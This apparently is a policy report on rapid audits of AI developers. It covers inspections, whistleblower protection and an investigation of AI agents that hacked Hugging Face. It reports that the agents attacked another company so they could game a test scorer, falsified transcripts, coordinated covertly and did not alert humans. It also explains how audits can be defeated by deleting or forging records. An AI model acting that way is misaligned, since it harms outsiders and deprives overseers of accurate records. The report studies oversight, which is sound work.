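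Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for acting before all the facts are known. Claussen and Bown compare the labour mechanism with food-safety rules, under which governments also stop products at the border, and note that denying bargaining rights can hardly cause as much public harm as unsafe food. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers is more like unsafe food in this respect. The damage is also harder to reverse. Most remedies under the labour mechanism are forward-looking and often involve repeating a vote, but no such repeat can undo what an agent did during a week uncontrolled on another company's servers.

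### What inspections achieve in ordinary workplaces

It is hard to show that inspections work. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces where people have just been hurt, so a simple comparison with uninspected workplaces makes the inspected ones look dangerous. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection makes inspections look more effective than they are, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more normal one whether or not an inspector comes.

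*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided both problems. California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random. The researchers compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries (medical bills and compensation for lost pay) fell by 26%. The researchers estimated the saving at about $355,000 per inspection.

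The inspections had no detectable effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or business survival. The sample of about 800 workplaces was too small to rule out a small loss of jobs, but the result counts against the claim that inspections must be ruinous for business.

A later paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), examined which sites an agency should inspect. It studied a federal OSHA programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The paper used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the sites with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well, and injuries are much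 easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

An inspection can also affect workplaces that no inspector visits. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied OSHA's practice of issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. Nearby employers in the same industry then complied better, and OSHA would have needed about 210 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release.

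Together these studies are good evidence that a short visit by an outsider with legal powers can change what a company does, but their estimates of the size of the effect can't be applied to AI. Injuries are common enough for researchers to count, and insurers record them. Serious AI incidents are rare and companies define them differently, so researchers would struggle to detect a 9% improvement across a dozen developers, even from an excellent audit programme. The factory effects also lasted for years, perhaps because a guard tends to stay on a machine once fitted, whereas a developer may replace its monitoring software within months of an audit.

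The methods for choosing sites don't transfer either. A regulator with twelve companies to watch could visit all of them, so it has no use for an algorithm that ranks thousands of plants. It has to choose the right team, system and week inside a company, and for that it needs a tip. The random inspections are a poor guide to visits prompted by tips, since they show what happens when an inspector arrives without a complaint. Johnson's finding on publicity looks more likely to transfer, because the few frontier developers watch one another closely. However, he studied local employers that faced similar inspectors, not global companies with large legal departments.

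### Who would complain?

Under the labour mechanism, a union can file a petition in its own name while the workers behind it stay anonymous, and in a plant with thousands of workers, the employer may be unable to tell who sent an anonymous tip. At an AI developer, perhaps six people know that a certain model ran without a monitor on certain days, and the company can look up who opened the relevant file. The details that make a tip useful to a rapid audit also help the employer identify its source.

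Employees at AI laboratories have begun to act together. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slower pace of development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a post in which Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. But an open letter does not create an organisation that could collect evidence, file a complaint and pay a lawyer when a signatory loses her job.

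Confidentiality agreements are a further deterrent. Companies with trade secrets use them, but in May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report and released former employees from the promise.

Others could complain too. A victim such as Hugging Face has its own logs, a cloud company may notice odd activity, and a business customer may find that a product doesn't do what the contract says. Rivals would have the skill to spot a violation, though they would also have an obvious motive to invent one. But none of these outsiders would be likely to learn that a monitor inside Larkfield was off.

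### What the law protects

California's frontier AI act forbids a developer to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

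This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Larkfield engineer, who worked near a team that cut a corner, might not qualify. She would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of a statute. That law would cover her because the act obliges a large developer to follow its own framework. It would offer less protection to someone worried about a dangerous practice that no rule forbids.

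Protection also depends on who receives the report. The AI act protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list non-profits such as METR, even though their staff may be the outsiders best able to understand the report.

The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors and former staff as well as employees. The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but European employment protections would probably do little for her if her American employer fired her.

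### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, when they examined OpenAI's records.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. In September its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear. A week later the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

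The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

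Wang, by contrast, said she was fired for accessing an executive's email. According to the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), she said she had once needed the inbox for her work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove her access. All three fired employees say they never received a written explanation. They had also been warning colleagues about new model designs that could make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor, and Korbak believes this was the real reason for his dismissal.

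OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter on monitoring and remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

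The outside researcher was Ryan Greenblatt, formerly chief scientist at Redwood, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, an Italian summary of the Journal's reporting. He was an outsider with strong views on OpenAI's designs, but he was also part of an inquiry that OpenAI had invited, because METR had hired him to speed up its analysis of the agents' logs. OpenAI reportedly suspected him of passing information to The Information, a news site that had written about the design of the company's Astra model. Greenblatt denies receiving sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni, or giving any to The Information.

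Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what either side has published. The researchers may have used disappearing messages because they had something to hide, or out of habit, as many people who work on sensitive subjects do. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, and there may be legal reasons for that, as Mowshowitz concedes in a commentary otherwise critical of the company. He also makes the fair point that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them.

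The dispute affects other employees regardless of who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones, according to CNBC. He has an interest in saying so, but some people at OpenAI have probably become more careful. An auditor with 30 days needs engineers who will answer questions the same day, without first asking a lawyer whether they could lose their jobs for answering.

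Clear rules would help with part of this. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, apart from categories such as model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. An auditor could miss something they need because of that exception, but engineers at least know what they can't share.

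The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR. It hasn't so far. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. These contracts between organisations don't by themselves protect an employee who answers the assessors' questions. A law on rapid audits could protect that employee by treating a report to an appointed auditor like a report to the attorney general.

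## What did six days inside OpenAI establish?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well they could attack software, with some of their safeguards switched off. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done and why.

The six-day inquiry at OpenAI is some of the best evidence so far on what a short visit to an AI developer can uncover. But it was voluntary, and nobody asked the researchers whether OpenAI had broken a rule, so it tested only the fact-finding part of a rapid audit, not judging compliance or imposing a penalty.

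### From break-in to publication

The dates below come from the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
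|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | 10 |
| 29–31 July | OpenAI and the investigators agree terms; first visit | 18 |
| 5–6 August | Second visit | 25 |
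| 15–16 August | Third visit | 35 |
| 19 August | Investigators submit the draft based on all three visits | 39 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports | 46 |

The inquiry took 28 days from agreement to publication. The investigators were on site for only six of those days, and OpenAI spent about ten others reviewing their drafts. The whole inquiry would just fit within the 30 days the regulator has in the invented Larkfield case, and it was shorter than the 45 days Mexico has to review a factory.

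It took 18 days for the outside researchers to get started. OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, and the researchers arrived nine days after that. In an update to its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had also been working with advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, since the early days of its response.

### The terms of the visit

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which also hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for the project. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for the analysis for free, and they valued that use at about $400,000. That is more than half of the roughly $750,000 per case that Congress set aside for monitoring Mexico's compliance with the USMCA.

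The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resembled questions that METR had just proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

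OpenAI also set the period under review, which officially ran from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later, which is why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an inquiry into a single week. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, and the agents' transcripts support this. But the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and those attacks were out of scope.

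The researchers could read the logs only at OpenAI's offices, according to the Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut details such as how the main model had been trained. The investigators state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. Readers can't check this, but the arrangement allowed the investigators to warn readers if OpenAI had cut something important.

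### Two days become six

OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. It gave them about 80 agent transcripts and about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. When the researchers asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day. In the first draft, the researchers wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

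On 3 August they asked for a much broader set of data. OpenAI replied that putting it together would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with what they already had.

On the second visit, the researchers tested how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

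For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find every agent that used the message board during the incident. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The same test now traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nothing suggests that it meant to mislead anyone, but the selection left out most of what had happened. The researchers could measure the gap because the messages gave them a separate list of activity to check the transcripts against. An auditor at any developer could do the same check with a separate record of activity. In the Larkfield case, the auditor would need the company's computing records for this.

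The extra data changed the findings. The researchers had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. On that visit they also discovered that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the researchers understood how the agents organised themselves only on the last day.

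### What the public learned

OpenAI first said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face to get secret information that would help them cheat on a capability test, Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model. OpenAI had already disclosed the message board in its Black Hat talk on 5 August, so the inquiry only added detail about it.

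The inquiry also revised the account of what the agents were trying to do. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, following OpenAI's first account, had reported that they were trying to collect solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way (the test's creators put the share at 30–40%), and agents with an impossible task looked for another way to pass.

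This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified these agents, and the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

The investigators also found that the agents had misunderstood the test. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked another company largely to get around this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never used such a check.

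Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did, so a developer evidently can't count on its agents to report one another.

OpenAI's own technical report appeared the same day and covered the whole two months of the incident, but in less depth. It traced the agents' unexpected communication back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

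Those admissions would interest a regulator more than most of the outside investigators' findings, because they concern the company's conduct. But no outsider had checked them. The investigators had agreed not to assess the claims in OpenAI's report and didn't see it before it came out, although OpenAI had read each of their drafts.

### What remained uncertain

The researchers couldn't run the unreleased model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could read what the model had done, but couldn't, for example, repeat the test with solvable tasks to see whether the agents still attacked anyone. They make a good case in their report that the impossible tasks contributed to the attack, but they couldn't determine how much. METR's own proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,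 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, would let investigators run the models involved and study their training data.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team said a similar investigation by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

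The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. It left a lot of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to reflect the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first review had been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the plan.

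The researchers didn't catch the model lying about the evidence, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. The number of messages comes mostly from simple text searches, so it is more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers and most of the report's claims about motives and deception, which depend on the model's judgment. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans deserves particular caution, because a model biased in the agents' favor would probably miss such attempts.

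Some of the records were also unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The team found only small, obvious tests and saw no sign of larger falsifications. But the automated search missed at least one falsified transcript that the researchers knew about, so the true share is probably higher. Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, and the transcripts together covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

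The investigators had almost no evidence from before 7 July. OpenAI had erased the earlier messages on 6 July while repairing a security flaw, and the investigators saw only one transcript from that period. OpenAI assured them that they weren't missing any critical steps, but they had no way to check this.

The investigators did not establish why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. They might have settled this quickly if they had been able to search OpenAI's system logs.

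### Was the access too limited?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the inquiry covered only a small part of the incident, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He would have prioritized the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure because it reveals more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

He is right about the scope. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one. A regulator would probably ask about these first, but the investigators would not have been allowed to investigate them even with more time.

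Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects to the secrecy. She told The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property, so AI companies could allow it too. The comparison is fair, but the law gives nuclear and aviation inspectors access without an invitation.

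The need for an invitation can also affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this influenced some of their judgment calls but that they stand by their conclusions. Any invited investigator, however honest, would face the same pressure.

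The report is the best reply to the critics. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's account, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew. He found the outsiders' report far more revealing. Without it, the public would have had only the company's version of how the agents reasoned and cooperated.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for cooperating with the inquiry. It handed over the agents' raw reasoning, which developers rarely show to outsiders. It raised the limit on the team's use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It twice invited the researchers back after they said their evidence was incomplete, when it could have let them publish a vaguer report and blamed the short visit.

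This shows that the inquiry was worth doing. But OpenAI could have refused any of these improvements, so the same terms might not work at a company that wanted to limit the damage. OpenAI's later agreements with outside assessors leave it with some of the same control. For example, Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff one assessor may speak to.

### What a law would have changed

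With legal powers, investigators could have set the scope themselves. They would probably have started with what OpenAI knew in May and June, what its rules required it to do about the warning signs, and whether it did so. They could have searched the system logs and interviewed the people who made the decisions. OpenAI could still have asked them to keep trade secrets out of the published version, but someone else would have decided what counted as a trade secret.

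A legal power would also have made it less important for the company to volunteer information. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such events is still voluntary.

Investigators with a court order would still have needed AI models to read such long transcripts, but they could have insisted on using models from more than one developer and comparing the results. This might have exposed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes and its sympathy for the attackers.

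A 30-day deadline would have been just about feasible. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, it would have expired on 19 August, the day the investigators submitted the draft based on all three visits. But they received the nearly complete set of transcripts only on day 26. If the deadline had applied only to the investigators, OpenAI could have handed over that evidence a week later than it did, leaving them to report on less than a third of the activity.

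The company therefore needs deadlines too. A rule might give it a week to hand over a complete set of records, and two or three days to comment on each draft. A week may be too short for an incident this complicated. OpenAI was still investigating when the researchers arrived, and it supplied a nearly complete set of records 12 days after saying that a broader set would need substantial extra time. But that search was simple, and the company might have done it sooner if a law had required it.

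A duty to preserve evidence would have come too late if it had begun when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, because OpenAI had erased the first message board ten days earlier. But OpenAI had opened an internal security investigation on 5 July, the day before it erased the messages. If the law had required developers to preserve records from the start of any such investigation, OpenAI would have had to copy the messages before repairing the system. The messages were short pieces of text and would have cost little to store.

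The unreleased model is a harder case. OpenAI may already have satisfied a preservation rule by encrypting it, but a model that nobody can run is of little use to investigators, so the law would also have to give them a right to test it under strict isolation. OpenAI could reasonably object that the model had already broken out of one test environment.

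## What can be checked in days, and what takes months?

An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a developer has published its safety framework. Finding out whether it has secretly trained a model could take years, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do it. Most rules take somewhere between an afternoon and years to check, depending mainly on how much evidence already exists and whether anyone besides the developer has a copy.

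### Six kinds of rule

The times in the table assume that the auditor has legal access to the evidence and already knows the company's systems, and that no one is deliberately hiding anything. Times labelled "estimate" are informed guesses, since no one seems to have published measured times for checks this narrow. The others follow the audit levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026.

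| Rule | Main evidence | Access needed | Realistic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer published a required document | The document, its date, the legal list of contents | Public website | Hours to 1 day (estimate) |
| It reported an incident on time | Security alerts, staff messages, the regulator's receipt | Incident records and the staff who handled them | 3–10 days (estimate) |
| It ran a promised test | Test plan, raw results, exact model version, computing records | Test logs; the same model version for a rerun | 1–2 weeks to confirm that the test took place; 3–8 weeks to rerun part of it (estimates) |
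| A promised safeguard is on | Current settings, history of changes, an independent list of model runs | Read-only access to settings and logs; a live test | 1–2 days for the present; 2–4 weeks for a past period (estimates) |
| Model weights are protected | Access lists, login records, results of trial break-ins | Security systems, data centres, security staff | 1–2 weeks for one control (estimate); months or longer for overall protection |
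| No undisclosed training or deployment took place | A full account of the company's chips and their use | Every cluster, including rented ones | Years of continuous oversight, and not yet feasible |

A duty to publish is the easiest to check, but the check proves very little. Anyone could confirm that Anthropic had published its February 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. Anthropic published another report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the law had required only a published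 report, Anthropic would have complied both times on the day it published.

When a company reports an incident late, the two sides will mostly argue about when it knew. Suppose a rule had given OpenAI 72 hours to report the Hugging Face break-in. If the 72 hours ran from the break-in on 11 July, OpenAI would have missed the deadline of 14 July. But its public account of 21 July would have been in time if they ran from 20 July, when OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

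The outside researchers didn't determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' unauthorised behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave the company 22 days to hand over documents about the incident. An auditor with direct access to security alerts and staff messages could probably work faster, if the rule defines what counts as knowing.

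Checking whether a developer ran a promised test is faster than rerunning it, because a test leaves plenty of evidence. If the plan, raw results, model version and computing records all agree, the test almost certainly took place. To rerun it, an outside assessor may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to get, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Even with all of these, the results will vary because models don't give the same answer every time. Assessors therefore tend to rerun a test only when its results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

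Assessors can also review a test's design without running it. They might discover that a test for biological weapons skills measured only general knowledge of microbiology, but they would miss any mistakes staff made while running the test. A rapid audit should usually check only whether the company tested the right model before deciding to release it, and leave the test's adequacy for later.

An auditor can check a single security control quickly. If a rule requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, the auditor can compare the approvals with the list of copies. A rule that requires "strong" protection is much harder to check, because a thief needs only one weak point. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may protect its public API well but leave its training servers or internal code exposed. They add that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets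 stolen.

To show that no secret training took place, the auditor has to account for all of the company's computing power, since any unexplained block of it could have been a training run. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult and expect auditors in shorter audits to take the company's word. But an honest executive could sign a false statement, because the company itself may not know how all of its computing power was used. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside four leading developers could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" in early 2026, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one if the company had actively looked for it, which is a good reason to require companies to look.

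### How many runs does an auditor need to check?

An auditor can easily establish whether a safeguard is on today by reading the settings and giving the monitor a harmless test case to see whether it raises a flag. To establish whether the safeguard was on during a past period, the auditor has to look at old runs, and a large developer's agents may produce far more of these than anyone can check. Checking a random sample solves part of this problem.

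Suppose 1% of a company's agent runs lacked the required monitoring. Each run that the auditor draws then has a 99% chance of being a monitored one. The chance that all 300 runs in a sample were monitored is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. In general, if a share p of the runs broke the rule, the chance that a sample of n runs includes at least one of them is:

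1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If only 0.1% of runs lacked monitoring, an auditor who checked 300 runs at random would have a 26% chance of finding at least one of them, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the share of runs in violation.

If matching a run to its monitoring record by hand takes 20 minutes, 300 runs would take 100 hours, or less than a week for a team of three. A script could do it much faster once someone has worked out how to link the logs.

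Sampling is better at proving a violation than at clearing a company. Larkfield, the invented developer, promised that a monitor would read every session, so a single unmonitored session breaks the promise. If an auditor samples 300 sessions and finds that all of them were monitored, the auditor can only say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of all sessions were unmonitored. At a company with a million sessions a month, that could still mean nearly 10,000 unmonitored ones.

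A company-wide sample would also be a poor way to follow up the Larkfield engineer's tip. Suppose the company's agents ran 200,000 sessions that quarter, and the accused team ran 440 of them during its eleven days without a monitor. That is 0.22% of the total, so a random sample of 300 would miss all of them more than half the time. If the auditor samples only that team's sessions from those dates, and the engineer is right, the first session checked will confirm the tip, so a good tip can save more time than a bigger audit team.

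### When records are missing or false

The calculation works only if the auditor samples from a complete list of runs and can tell whether each one was monitored. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs, 1,000 of them unmonitored, and someone deletes 900 of the unmonitored runs from the list before the auditor arrives. Only about 0.1% of the remaining runs are unmonitored, so the chance of finding one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 26%. If all 1,000 are deleted, the chance is zero, however many runs the auditor checks. People who hide violations are also likely to start with the worst ones, so any that the auditor does find may look fairly harmless.

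The list can be incomplete even if nobody has deleted anything, as OpenAI's first batches of transcripts were. If an auditor samples from the monitor's records, every run in the sample will have been monitored, so a company that left half its runs unmonitored would appear to have monitored them all.

False entries have much the same effect as missing ones. If someone adds fake monitoring records to the unmonitored runs and the auditor recognises only half of the fakes, a violation rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the chance of catching a violation by checking 300 runs falls to 78%. The fakes could come from AI agents as well as people, since agents falsified some of the transcripts at OpenAI.

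A larger sample doesn't help much against any of this. The auditor needs a second, independent list to compare with the first. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing a company's public documents with its private ones and paying rewards to whistleblowers. If the two lists don't match, the auditor can't rely on a clean sample, although the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied.

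### Four levels of assurance

Since a clean result can mean different things, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence each audit deserves. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor spends more time, sees more and relies less on the company's own statements.

| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible (as of January 2026) |
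|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Hidden systems; concealment; policies that staff don't follow | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; computing records; incident reports; interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training | Early to mid-2026 |
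| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

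Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels depended on significant investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

In the sample conclusions for these levels, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model, and an AAL-3 auditor could confirm that the company disclosed every training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

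A 30-day audit belongs at AAL-1 by length, but the levels describe much broader examinations than the one in the Larkfield case. A regulator with legal powers could demand AAL-2 evidence, such as logs, computing records and interviews, covering one team over eleven days. It seems reasonable to expect AAL-2 confidence on that one point within a month, although nobody has tested this.

Asking a smaller question won't get an auditor to AAL-3, because it doesn't rule out determined deception. Someone may have falsified the records needed to answer that question.

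### One system on one day

Even a correct finding misleads people who apply it to setups the auditor didn't test. A model's behaviour depends on its weights and on the software around it, including its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and the threshold at which a monitor raises a flag. Engineers can change any of this software without changing the weights. The auditor's conclusion may then describe a setup that the company no longer uses, or uses only for some customers, a problem Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The change can be as small as relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. If the company gave the auditor a test copy, the audited setup may never have been in real use.

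Because of drift, a rapid audit's findings about one period are weak evidence about earlier or later ones. If the auditor sees in April that Larkfield's monitor is on, that is weak evidence that it was on in March, so the auditor needs the history of changes. A finding about March is also weak evidence about May. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically once those conditions change. For Larkfield, the regulator could require an automatic alert whenever someone switches the monitor off or exempts a team from it. That would cost little and might make a second audit unnecessary.

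Another common mistake is to judge a company by one audited system, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A developer may at once have a public chatbot, early versions of its next model, copies adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. An auditor who spent a month on Larkfield's chatbot might find excellent monitoring and never hear of the unreleased model. Larkfield could then quote that accurate finding in its advertising.

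The same mistake can be unfair to the company, because eleven bad days in one team don't show that Larkfield's monitoring is poor in general. The auditor's report should therefore name the team, the model and the dates, and the regulator shouldn't make public claims that go beyond them.

### How long a whole company takes

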